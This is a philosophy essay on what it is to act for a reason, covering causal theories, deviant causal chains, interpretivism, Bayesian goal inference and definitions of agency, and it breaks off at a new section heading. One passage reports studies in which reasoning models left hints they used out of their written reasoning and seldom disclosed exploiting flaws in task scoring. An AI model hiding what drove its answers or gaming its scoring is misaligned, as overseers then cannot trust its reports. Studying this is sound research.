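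The climber's hands can respond to a fact that is a reason for him without responding because it is a reason. Suppose he gets more frightened the heavier his companion is, and his grip loosens as his fear grows. The extra weight gives him more reason, by his own lights, to let go, and his hands respond to it. But they would loosen just as much if he knew that the falling man would drag him down too. Similarly, Ines pours away anything that smells sour, including the kefir that she knows is harmless.

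So the repair makes reasons-responsiveness part of the definition of acting for a reason. Someone acts for a reason only if the process that produces her action is responsive to reasons and is responding to that reason on this occasion. This also strengthens the argument that agents must respond to reasons, which relied on the premise that nothing can act for a reason unless its behaviour is sensitive to reasons. That premise follows from this definition.

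Acting for a reason requires much less responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require for moral responsibility. An addict who would take his drug whatever the reasons against it still takes it for a reason if he wants relief and would switch to another drug if he thought it worked better. He responds to reasons about how to get relief, which is enough to make his wish for relief his reason. The climber's hands don't respond even to reasons of that sort.

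The repair also has a problem that came up in the debate about responsibility. To say what someone would have done if her reasons had been different, we have to decide what to hold fixed, and that is as hard here as it was in the cases of Jones and the agoraphobic man.

Another difficulty is that the sensitivity can come from someone else. Imagine a paralysed man whose doctor watches his brain on a scanner. Whenever she sees what he intends to do with his arm, she decides whether to help, and if she does, she stimulates the right muscles. The arm's movements match the man's intentions perfectly, but it isn't clear whether he is moving his arm or the doctor is moving it for him. Excluding causal chains that run through someone else's decisions seems to give the right answer here without excluding the woman with the radio transmitter. But this looks ad hoc, because sensitivity was supposed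 to explain what makes an action the person's own.

Saying that the climber's hands must open *because* his reason favours opening them may also be circular, since this "because" is very close to the one Davidson wanted to explain. We can get out of the circle by listing what the person would do in various circumstances, but the list will always need exceptions for distraction, panic and the like. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism for a related reason. Conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant case would amount to exceptionless laws about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and Davidson had independent arguments that there are no such laws.

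Even if Davidson and Keil are right that we can't complete the definition, this doesn't show that reasons aren't causes. It is also hard to say exactly how a wedding must affect a guest for her to remember it. It isn't enough that she wrote an account of it, forgot everything and then read the account. But we can still be sure that she doesn't remember the wedding if it had no effect on her.

### Anscombe's question

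Anscombe, writing before Davidson, started from the question "Why?" that asks for an agent's reason. According to Rowland Stout's chapter *Acting for a reason* (2005), she thought that the answer both explains the action and, in some weak sense, justifies it.

A thought can cause someone to do something without being their reason for doing it. In one of Anscombe's examples, someone who knocked a cup off a table explains that she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. This is what Anscombe calls a "mental cause", not a reason. The climber could likewise say only that the thought of letting go frightened him and his hands slipped. So Anscombe can explain why he didn't act for a reason without specifying the right kind of causal chain.

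For Anscombe, a reason explains an action by showing where the action fits in an order of means and ends, as with the man at the pump, so we don't have to look for an event just before his arm moved.

The Charles case is hard for this approach because two motives fit the act and the agent may be wrong about which he has. Someone who follows Anscombe might say that the rest of what he does shows which motive he acted on. If the poisoner poured the next dose down the sink when Charles's pain went away, he was acting to save Charles pain, but if he gave Charles a double dose instead, he wasn't. This seems a good reply, but it uses the same test of sensitivity as the repaired causal account. Davidson would then ask what makes it true that the poisoner would behave one way and not the other, and it is hard to think of an answer that leaves out causes.

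In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul argues that recent versions of Anscombe's view have their own problem with deviance. On these versions, an action is intentional because the agent knows, without observing themselves, what they are doing. But people also know about side effects in this way. A man who mows his lawn early on Sunday may know that he is waking his neighbour, although he isn't mowing in order to wake her. Paul thinks the causal theory can exclude the side effect more easily, since the wish to wake her played no part in making him mow. Anscombe would have said that the man's answer to "Why are you waking her?" distinguishes the side effect from what he does intentionally. But to use that reply, her followers have to rely on the man's reasons as well as his knowledge of what he is doing.

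### Mental states or facts?

Jonathan Dancy's quarrel with Davidson is about what reasons are. Davidson called the belief and the pro attitude themselves the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action sets out Dancy's argument, from his book *Practical Reality* (2000), that this can't be right:

1. It must be possible to act for a good reason, so the reason for which someone acts must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of her action.
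2. What counts in favour of an action is normally a fact about the world, such as the fact that it is raining.
3. If people's reasons for acting were mental states, they would never be facts of this kind.
4. Therefore, people's reasons for acting are not mental states.

Dancy concludes that the reasons we act for are facts, or what we suppose to be facts. When someone takes an umbrella, her reason is that it is raining, not her belief that it is.

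A defender of Davidson might say that to act for a good reason is to act on a mental state whose content is a good reason. The Stanford entry replies that this either concedes that the reason is the content or merely insists that a mental state can be a good reason. The causal theory seems able to accept the concession with little change, since it requires only that mental states be among an action's causes and can let the reason be what a belief is about. If so, Dancy has corrected Davidson about what a reason is but has not refuted the causal condition. His view also leaves unanswered Davidson's question of what distinguishes acting for a reason from merely having one, because Priya can regard two facts as favouring cycling and cycle because of only one of them.

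Actions based on false beliefs are harder for Dancy to explain. Sam drinks a glass of petrol because he takes it for gin and tonic. In 2000 Dancy held that Sam's reason can explain his action even though it is false. On that view, Sam drank because the glass contained gin and tonic, though it actually contained petrol. Few philosophers accept explanations like this. By 2014 Dancy had changed his mind, and said that the action is explained by the fact that Sam drank *for the reason that* the glass contained gin and tonic. This can be true although the glass contained petrol. But Dancy had wanted what explains Sam's drinking to be the same as what moved him to drink, and on the later view it no longer is. The later view also takes for granted the relation of acting for a reason, which is what we were trying to understand.

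It is simpler to distinguish what explains an action from what moves the agent, as Alvarez does. The fact that Sam believes the glass contains gin and tonic then explains why he drinks, but it isn't what moves him. Davidson's causal condition accommodates this case, since false beliefs cause actions in the same way as true ones. Anscombe's question "Why?" also works for Sam, who can answer that the glass contains gin and tonic.

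### The lucky skater

Jennifer Hornsby accepts that Sam has a reason of a sort, namely what he believes. But she thinks people sometimes act for reasons in a fuller sense, where the reason is a fact, and that they can do this only if they know the fact. In her example, a skater called Edmund keeps to the edge of a pond because a friend, whom he has every reason to trust, tells him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea what the ice is like and only wants to keep Edmund away from the middle, but the ice there happens to be thin.

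Edmund's belief that the ice is thin is true and justified. Even so, Hornsby thinks he keeps to the edge because he believes the ice is thin, not because it is thin. John Hyman draws the same conclusion from the idea that to know a fact is to be able to be guided by it. Edmund can't be guided by the state of the ice, since neither he nor his friend has any access to it.

Edmund meets Davidson's conditions. His belief and his wish to stay dry cause him to keep to the edge, and his skating is sensitive to what he believes, but not to how thick the ice is. Even if the ice had been a foot thick, his friend would have told him the same story and he would have skated in the same place. The connection fails between the fact and his belief, rather than between the belief and the hands, as it does in the climber's case.

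But it is less clear that *knowledge* is what Edmund lacks. Dustin Locke discusses a man driving through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. He happens to see the one real barn and drives towards it. Most philosophers say that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. Yet he seems to be guided by the fact that there is a barn there. He believes there is a barn because he sees it, whereas the thin ice plays no part in producing Edmund's belief. Perhaps, then, a person can act for a fact as long as the fact gives rise to her belief in a suitable way. This would be a weaker requirement than knowledge, though we would still have to say what makes a way suitable, and that is another version of Davidson's problem.

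Dancy rejects the knowledge requirement because he thinks acting for a reason is just treating something one believes as a ground for acting. He and Hornsby may both be right about Edmund, since they are describing different relations. Edmund's motivating reason is that the ice is thin, because he keeps to the edge in light of that consideration, but he isn't responding to the fact that the ice is thin. Like Sam, he is no less an agent for that. But if the claim that agents respond to reasons is supposed to be about real reasons, it matters to that claim that Edmund can act on a true and well-supported belief without responding to any fact about the ice.

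### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks some of the disagreement about reasons comes from assuming that all purposive action is of one kind. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. The fact that she likes lilies might count in favour of this, or the fact that she likes getting flowers of any sort. What makes one of these facts his reason, and not the other?

Butterfill describes two views of what makes Sarah's liking lilies Ashwin's reason for buying them. "Mentalists", including Davidson, say it depends on the content of Ashwin's state of mind, while "teleologists", such as Ruth Millikan and Rowland Stout, say it depends on the function of his action. On Millikan's version, very roughly, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if buying people lilies has cheered them up in the past because they liked lilies, and if he buys lilies now because of those successes. Each side can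 define the other's key notion in its own terms, so the two can agree in every case about what someone's reason is while disagreeing about which notion explains the other.

Butterfill proposes that the Teleologist and the Mentalist are each right about a different kind of action. If you see that the last bus is about to leave, you may simply run. You might be running to reach the bus before it goes, or so that the driver will see you and wait, but you probably haven't thought about it. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective", and thinks the Teleologist explains them correctly. He reserves the phrase "actions done for reasons" for those that happen partly because the agent is aware of her reasons as reasons, and thinks the Mentalist explains these correctly.

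Butterfill uses an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine to show that unreflective actions can be purposive. A rat learned that pressing a lever produced sugar solution. The experimenters then made it ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and withheld the solution until it recovered. When the rat got back to the lever, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. Once some solution arrived, the rat avoided it and stopped pressing. Butterfill argues that if a mere association with the sugar controlled the pressing, the aversion should have reduced it from the start. He infers that the rat was pressing to get sugar and hadn't yet found out that it no longer liked it.

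As Butterfill describes it, the experiment doesn't quite exclude habit. A rat that pressed levers out of habit would also begin vigorously and might stop when the result disgusted it. Butterfill says that he has left out the controls, and the inference depends on them. Habit doesn't easily explain why, in related experiments by the same researchers, rats that had tasted the sugar again away from the lever pressed it less afterwards, even though it now produced nothing.

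Butterfill gives an example of an action that only the Mentalist can explain. A man overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose but is irrational by his own standards. If his reasons were just the conditions under which such actions normally succeed, they would all favour overtaking, and we couldn't explain why he is irrational rather than unlucky. A Teleologist could answer that showing off has often impressed people and just fails here. But the same would be true of a man who wrongly thought that his passenger admired fast driving, and that man wouldn't be irrational.

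If there are two kinds of purposive action, the rat isn't a counterexample to Davidson's account, nor is the reckless driver one to Millikan's. That would end the part of the dispute in which each side accuses the other of getting all purposive action wrong. But it wouldn't explain the difference between the two versions of Priya, who may be fully aware of both of her reasons for cycling.

It is also doubtful whether awareness of reasons as reasons is what Davidson's account was missing. Butterfill argues that it is, using the example of Richard, who wants a junior colleague to think well of him. His belief that she is very rich makes him show her favour, although he is convinced that rich people are above being impressed by favouritism. Her wealth isn't his reason, and Butterfill's explanation is that Richard doesn't see it as one. But Richard's behaviour also fails the test of sensitivity,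 because he would show her favour whether or not he thought it would work. We could therefore explain his case by his lack of sensitivity alone, and even a rat pressing a lever can be sensitive in this way.

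## Acting for a reason as the best explanation of behaviour

We often can't tell directly which of someone's wishes caused her to act, so we ask what best explains what she did. If Leila takes an umbrella out when the sky is clear, we might suppose she expects rain later. According to the explanation claim, the coming rain is her reason if it best explains why she took the umbrella, given what she knows, believes and aims at.

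### What knowledge, belief and aim contribute

Suppose it is going to rain at four, and Leila takes an umbrella to work. She has heard the forecast, believes it and wants to stay dry on her way home. The coming rain then explains very well why she takes the umbrella. We can change her knowledge, beliefs and aims one at a time to see what each contributes.

If she doesn't mind getting wet, her knowledge that it will rain no longer explains why she has the umbrella, and we have to look for another aim, such as returning it to a friend. Even when we have identified the fact that someone is responding to, we can be wrong about their aim. Bridges imagines an eight-year-old who comes indoors because it is raining. His parent assumes that he wants to stay dry, but he has come to fetch his boots so that he can stamp in puddles, so the parent is wrong about his reason even though he is responding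 to the rain.

Now suppose Leila does want to stay dry but thinks the forecast is wrong. It is still going to rain, but that can't be why she takes the umbrella.

Finally, suppose she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain at four, but only because she has misread last week's forecast. Her belief still explains why she carries the umbrella, but the rain itself doesn't, because she has no access to it, just as Edmund the skater had no access to the thin ice. What she doesn't know matters too. If there is a spare umbrella in her office, carrying another one makes sense only if she doesn't know about it.

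### Finding a reason and making it one

The explanation claim has an evidential reading and a constitutive one. On the evidential reading, we find out what someone's reason was by looking for the best explanation of their behaviour. A doctor reasons like this when she infers from a rash that a child has measles. The rash is her evidence, but the illness is measles because a particular virus causes it. On the constitutive reading, something is the person's reason *because* it is the best explanation. Similarly, for a set of measurements to have a rising trend is just for the best-fitting line to slope upwards.

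Nearly everyone, including Davidson, could accept the evidential reading, but it isn't an account of what acting for a reason is. The constitutive reading is such an account, and it belongs with interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs and goals is to behave in a way that is best made sense of by ascribing them.

The readings differ over the man who poisons Charles and wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Suppose both motives fit equally well with everything he does and would do in other circumstances. On the evidential reading, one motive rather than the other may still have moved him, although we could never tell which from his behaviour, whereas on the constitutive reading there is no further fact about which one moved him.

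On the constitutive reading, the best explanation has to be the best one given all the facts about what Leila does and would do, not the best one available to a particular observer. If her neighbour has never seen a forecast, his best explanation may be that she always carries an umbrella, but this can't change why she took it. In practice nobody has all the facts, so even if the constitutive reading is right, we still have to treat our own best explanation as evidence of why she acted.

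### What makes an explanation the best

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett holds that a good explanation lets us predict what something will do without too much effort. We can predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up or from what someone designed it to do. We can also take the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what is sensible given its beliefs and desires. This lets us predict that Leila will put up the umbrella at four, which would be very hard to work out from the state of her nerves and muscles. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

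In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it wants the room to be warm" are about equally simple. For a computer that plays the board game Go well, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

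One objection is that this makes having reasons depend on who is doing the predicting. A being who could calculate the path of every particle could predict what Leila does without appealing to her beliefs. Dennett replies that such a being would miss a real pattern. For example, it would not notice that if Leila had lost her umbrella, she would have taken a raincoat for the same reason.

Davidson used a different standard. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he imagined someone trying to understand a speaker without knowing anything about her language or her beliefs. If the speaker assents to some sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter will take the sentence to be about rain, assuming that the speaker is usually right about the weather. This assumption is part of the "principle of charity", according to which we should prefer interpretations that make a person's beliefs mostly true and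 consistent, by our own standards, and her choices mostly reasonable given those beliefs. Davidson thought that if we couldn't interpret something in this way, we would have no grounds for crediting it with beliefs.

If he was right, nobody could be like the man who is wrong about everything around him and flees from imaginary enemies. We couldn't say that the man's beliefs were about enemies or running unless many of them fitted his surroundings. This would help to show that every agent responds to some real reasons, not only apparent ones. But one can object that an interpreter who shares an agent's mistakes will take the agent's false beliefs to be true. Charity also allows many particular errors, such as Sam's about his drink.

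Davidson combined charity with his view that reasons are causes. Charity helps to settle which beliefs and desires the poisoner has, but which of them he acts on depends on which cause him to act. Davidson therefore accepted only the evidential reading for the question of which ones he acts on.

In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Scott Sehon drops the causal condition. He argues that explaining an action by its purpose is not giving a causal explanation, but that there are still facts about what people's behaviour is for. To find the purpose, we look for a goal that the behaviour is well suited to achieve, given the agent's beliefs, and that is worth achieving from her point of view. The best explanation is the one that makes her most rational.

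The corrupt finance minister is a difficult case for this standard. She taxes sugary drinks to enrich her husband, but the tax is also well suited to reducing child obesity, which is a much better goal. Sehon can answer that we have to look at everything she does. If she drafts the tax so that it also falls on sugar-free drinks, but only those made by her husband's rivals, the aim of reducing obesity will no longer fit her behaviour. This seems right, but the simplest tax might happen to serve both aims perfectly. Then our only reason to attribute the nobler aim to her would be that it is nobler, which is poor evidence that she has it.

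### A calculation

We can make the idea of a best explanation more precise with Bayes' rule. After we have seen some behaviour, the probability of an explanation is proportional to how probable it was beforehand multiplied by how probable it made the behaviour.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing what Leila takes with her, we think there is a 0.3 chance that she expects rain and a 0.1 chance that she means to return a friend's umbrella today. Otherwise she acts from habit and takes whatever she usually takes. The chance that she takes the umbrella is 0.8 if she expects rain, 0.9 if she means to return it, since she might forget, and 0.1 if she acts from habit.

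| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance that she takes the umbrella | Product | Probability after she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects rain | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| She is returning it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Habit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.39, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Habit was initially the most probable explanation and is now the least probable. Leila's behaviour would be most likely if she were returning the umbrella, but that isn't the best explanation because it was improbable beforehand.

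We then see her walk past her friend's house without stopping. This is very likely if she expects rain or is acting from habit (0.9 in each case), but unlikely if she is returning the umbrella (0.05, since she might plan to stop on her way back). Applying the rule again gives about 0.79 for rain, 0.02 for returning the umbrella and 0.20 for habit.

The list of possible explanations includes habit, so the best one may not be a reason. The list also has to be complete. Leila might be taking the umbrella both because of the rain and to return it. Unless we include that combined possibility, evidence for one reason will count as evidence against the other in the calculation.

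The result is easier to interpret on the evidential reading, where 0.79 is how confident we should be that she is acting because she expects rain. On the constitutive reading, it would have to mean that we are 79 per cent confident that rain would remain the best explanation if we knew everything she would do, since it can't mean that the rain is 79 per cent of her reason.

### Goals in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people attribute goals in roughly this way. They told 16 participants to expect films of intelligent aliens moving towards goals. Each of the 99 films showed a dot moving across a grid with three goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall in the way. The film paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

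The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several mathematical models. The main models used Bayes' rule to infer the dot's goal from its route, on the assumption that a dot tends to take the shortest route to its goal but sometimes takes a worse step. The most successful model also allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for a model in which the dot kept a single goal throughout.

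However, a very simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96. It made the same predictions as the better models for most of the films. The more informative films had a gap in the wall, which was a short cut to B. If the dot went round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps pointed equally towards both. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The simple rule did not predict this preference for A because it used only the dot's last step.

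In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the dot's path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. Their judgements correlated at 0.95 with the changing-goal model, 0.91 with the simple rule, and 0.57 with the model that had a single fixed goal. So people seem to expect goals to last for a time but not permanently.

This is good evidence about how people find goals, at least in simple mazes. It doesn't show that they find the right ones.

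### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues used the same method to test whether something has a goal at all. They moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons and compared two kinds of explanation for its movement. In one, the triangle is a "device" that chooses each step by a rule based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. In the other, it is an "agent" that takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional slips. Before the triangle moved, they gave the two kinds of explanation equal probability.

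When the triangle went round in circles, the device explanation was far more probable than the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The ratio was nearly 100,000 to one when a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. Its route was inefficient, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a device following simple rules about what was in front of it would have been very unlikely to get there.

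A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" covers everything it did, without the further claim that it wanted to avoid walls. The agent explanation was also at a disadvantage, because reaching a balloon was the only sort of goal on the list. When the triangle moved at random, the device explanation scored 0.92, although both explanations fitted badly. Presumably, then, something acts for a reason only if the reason explains its behaviour reasonably well, and not just better than rival explanations do.

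In another trial the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fitted this movement better when agents were assumed to keep a single goal, but the agent explanation fitted far better once they were allowed to change goals. So whether we count something as having goals can depend on whether we assume that goals can change.

Whether something is best explained as an agent can also depend on the observer. A program that works out the best route to a balloon is itself a device, so an observer with unlimited computing power could redescribe any agent as a device, with a description that is longer by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues accept this and treat the probability that something is an agent as relative to an observer's knowledge and abilities.

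Neither the triangle nor the dots that Baker and colleagues showed people had any goals, because the experimenters chose their paths. This is a problem for the constitutive reading if the behaviour in question is only the path, since the best explanation of the path may well be that the triangle is heading for a balloon. A defender of that reading should say that the best explanation of *everything* that happens refers to the experimenters' goals, since the triangle would stop if they stopped controlling it. The case resembles Frankfurt's example of the spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. Once we include the boy and his strings, we no longer need the spider's goals to explain how it moves.

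An explanation may also fit all the behaviour we have observed but fail in new circumstances. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) treated Dennett's stance as the foundation of our concept of an agent. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that even if an AI system has behaved as though it had a certain goal in every situation we have observed, we need some reason to expect it to do so in different situations. jbkjr answered that we can demand explanations that carry over to new situations, but conceded that finding them requires assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed. Their exchange suggests that even if a pattern in something's behaviour makes it an agent, the best evidence for that pattern may be the internal workings that produce it.

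### Opposite goals that fit equally well

So far we have assumed that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They explain behaviour with a goal and a "planner" that turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. They prove that, for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour.

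For example, Leila may want to get soaked and be so irrational that she always does whatever serves her aims worst. This explanation predicts that she will take the umbrella, put it up at four, and take a raincoat if she can't find the umbrella. More observation can't rule it out, because the proof holds even if we know what she would do in every possible situation. A machine that used this explanation to try to help her would take her umbrella away.

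Preferring simpler explanations doesn't let us distinguish a goal from its opposite if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are simpler still. Leila might have no goals and a planner that produces her behaviour regardless, or she might have the single goal of doing exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation of a human being would be more complicated than these, because it would have to describe all her biases. In one study, the amount people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full explanation would have to include how strong this effect was for chocolate and for wine. They call this claim about complexity a conjecture, but the point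 about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. We can't learn these assumptions from behaviour, and people must already share some of them, since they often agree in their judgements of each other.

Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind, and on the constitutive reading it is a good reply. If wanting to stay dry partly consists in tending to do what will keep you dry, then nobody could want to get soaked while reliably doing everything she can to avoid it, so the reversed explanation describes something impossible. The principle helps less on the evidential reading, where we would have to show that charitable explanations are usually true. But a person who worked out what would get her soaked and then did the opposite would presumably have something in her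 head that caused the reversal. The evidential reading can therefore appeal to facts besides behaviour, which we might discover by intervening on what happens inside her.

If our standards help to make it true that someone has a certain reason, as the constitutive reply holds, its defenders have to say whose standards count when they differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The disagreements are modest, since cultures agree about simple cases such as why people use umbrellas, but they might matter in a case like the poisoner's.

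### Ignorance and bad reasoning

We can attribute the wrong goal to an agent if we ignore what it doesn't know. *Goal-directedness*, an essay about when goals explain behaviour, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. Because the wasp ends up in the trap instead of flying home with sugar, the goal of being trapped seems to fit its behaviour better than the goal of getting sugar. Similarly, a weak chess program that loses most of its games might seem to be trying to lose.

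To avoid these conclusions, we have to include the agent's limitations in the explanation. The wasp wants sugar but doesn't understand traps, and the program wants to win but can't look many moves ahead. The program may also have peculiar beliefs. The essay gives a hypothetical example of a program that knows how to win from a certain position but treats its two knights as different pieces. When it reaches that position with the "wrong" knight, the program doesn't recognise the position and may lose.

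A choice that looks bad can make sense once we account for the agent's limits. Suppose an animal gains 2 points from eating a sweet berry and loses 100 from eating a poisonous one, but can't tell them apart. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, eating one does more harm than good on average, so the animal should leave them all alone. An observer who can tell the berries apart might wonder why it refuses good food.

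We can rescue any hypothesis about an agent's goal by supposing that the agent made suitable mistakes, so we should count each additional mistake against the hypothesis and look for independent evidence that the agent made it. We can test the wasp by offering it a trap without sugar and sugar without a trap. If it ignores the empty trap and goes to the sugar, we can explain why it enters a sugared trap without supposing that it wants to be caught.

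### Reasons that leave the choice open

If a raincoat would have kept Leila just as dry, her choice is like the one between the film and the concert, and the rain doesn't explain why she took the umbrella rather than the raincoat. Raz thought such choices are typical, so he concluded that a complete explanation of an action has to include something besides the agent's reasons. This could be a "thick" desire, an attachment that reason permits but doesn't require. If he is right, a reason by itself would seldom be the best explanation of what someone does.

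Bridges agrees that reasons seldom single out one option, but denies that this makes them incomplete explanations. Whether an explanation is complete depends on what the person asking wants to know. If a friend asks why you drove into town and you answer that you wanted a haircut, she will usually be satisfied. If she asks why you didn't take the train, you can tell her that there are hardly any trains now. If she then asks why, you may end up discussing the mayor's handling of the budget. There is no point in this series at which every explanation of your drive becomes complete.

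He also points out that a reason for doing one thing is not always a reason against doing another. Suppose you bake your neighbour a cake to thank him, though a bottle of wine would have done just as well. Your wish to thank him is also a reason to give him wine, but it still explains why you baked the cake, because it shows the point of baking it.

The umbrella calculation supports Bridges. It compares explanations of what Leila did, not the umbrella with the raincoat. If she would have been equally happy with a raincoat, the chance that she takes the umbrella when she expects rain might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Her taking it would then raise the probability that she expects rain to about 0.44 instead of 0.62, but expecting rain would still be the best of the three explanations. So an action is weaker evidence for a reason that leaves more alternatives open, but that reason can still be the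 one the person acted for.

### Coherence

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, observes that accounts like Dennett's require coherence. On these accounts, we ascribe goals to make sense of a pattern in behaviour, so something whose actions kept undoing one another would show no pattern and have no goals. Accounts that treat beliefs and goals as real states inside a system don't have this consequence, because each state could exist however badly it fitted with the others.

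One might object to the explanation claim on this basis. People are often incoherent but still act for reasons. Omar knows he ought to rest before his exam but goes to the basketball game anyway. If the best explanation of his behaviour had to be the most coherent one, we might have to say, falsely, that he doesn't really care about the exam.

Shea argues that accounts based on real inner states should also demand coherence, though he says that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people. His example is someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants her friends to think well of her. If she weighed these aims differently from one minute to the next, she would achieve neither. The better a system is at pursuing many goals, the more it needs a way to stop them from undermining each other.

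Shea's point seems right about agents as a whole but not about each of their actions. A creature whose every action worked against the one before would hardly be pursuing anything. Omar's evening out conflicts with one of his goals, but it fits his wish to see the game, and his worrying about the exam on the way there fits his caring about it. We can treat coherence as raising an explanation's prior probability, which evidence can outweigh, rather than as a requirement for every explanation.

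### What agents say about their reasons

Asking Leila why she took the umbrella would usually give us excellent evidence, but it may not let us avoid these difficulties. People can be wrong about their own reasons, as Davidson's poisoner may be, and sometimes they lie.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such mistakes in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked them to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

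Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to what influences them and answer such questions by working out what would plausibly explain their behaviour. If so, the shoppers were looking for the best explanation of their own choices, as we do with Leila, but settled on a wrong one.

The study shows that people can be unaware of what causes their choices, but it is less clear that the shoppers were wrong about their *motivating* reasons. Nobody thinks that being on the right makes stockings better, so position was at most an explanatory reason. Perhaps a shopper examined the pair on the right last, and this made its knit seem finer to her. If she then chose it because the knit seemed finer, she reported her reason correctly, even though the knit was no finer and she didn't know why it had seemed so. But the results also fit the possibility that she chose the pair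 first and thought of the knit only when someone asked her.

Researchers have run similar tests on reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answers to questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, further training raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. When models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of a task, they mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

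Other tests have given higher figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used seven types of cue, such as misleading examples, and found that R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall rates for different reasoning models ranged from about 40 to 90 per cent. These studies used different models and cues, so the figures don't show that models' accounts have become more complete. They do show that a model's account of its reasoning often leaves out something that affected its answer, and that the frequency of these omissions varies widely.

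*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. An incomplete account may still be accurate in what it includes. If Leila says that she took the umbrella because of the rain and doesn't mention that it was hanging by the door, she hasn't misled anyone, even if she would have forgotten it if it had been in a cupboard. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post about Chen's experiment, objected that using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. If so, we might learn little from the results about tasks that a model can do only by working through them in writing.

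A hint also differs from the position of a pair of stockings in that it can be a good reason. If someone who has seen the answers tells you that the answer is A, that counts in favour of answering A. So when a model leaves out a hint that changed its answer, it may be leaving out its reason, or only something that influenced it as position influenced the shoppers. We can't tell which from the rates at which models mention hints. It would help to know whether the model would still have followed the hint if the question had made clear that someone had picked the letter at random. If so, it was treating the hint much as Ines treats a sour smell, and the hint was not its reason for answering A.

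## Causal tests of being moved by reasons

We could test whether a hint was a model's reason for its answer by making the hint worthless, telling the model, and seeing whether it still followed the hint. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on experiments like this. It takes from Dennett the idea that agents are "moved by reasons", which it interprets to mean that an agent chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants. It therefore defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that maps what it observes to what it does) if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

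Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets its price to maximise profit as an example of an agent. If its customers started to care more about price and the firm found out, it would probably change the price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it fits by accident. It may be as good at stopping water as the firm's price is at making money, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues asked how well a goal explains what a thing actually does, and Kenton and colleagues object that this could lead us to mistake the rock for an agent.

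The definition also excludes cruise control, which was a problem for the argument that agents must respond to reasons because they control what they do. If someone rewired a car so that opening the throttle on a hill slowed the car further, the cruise control would keep opening the throttle, because it is sensitive to the car's speed but not to the effect of opening the throttle.

### A mouse on ice

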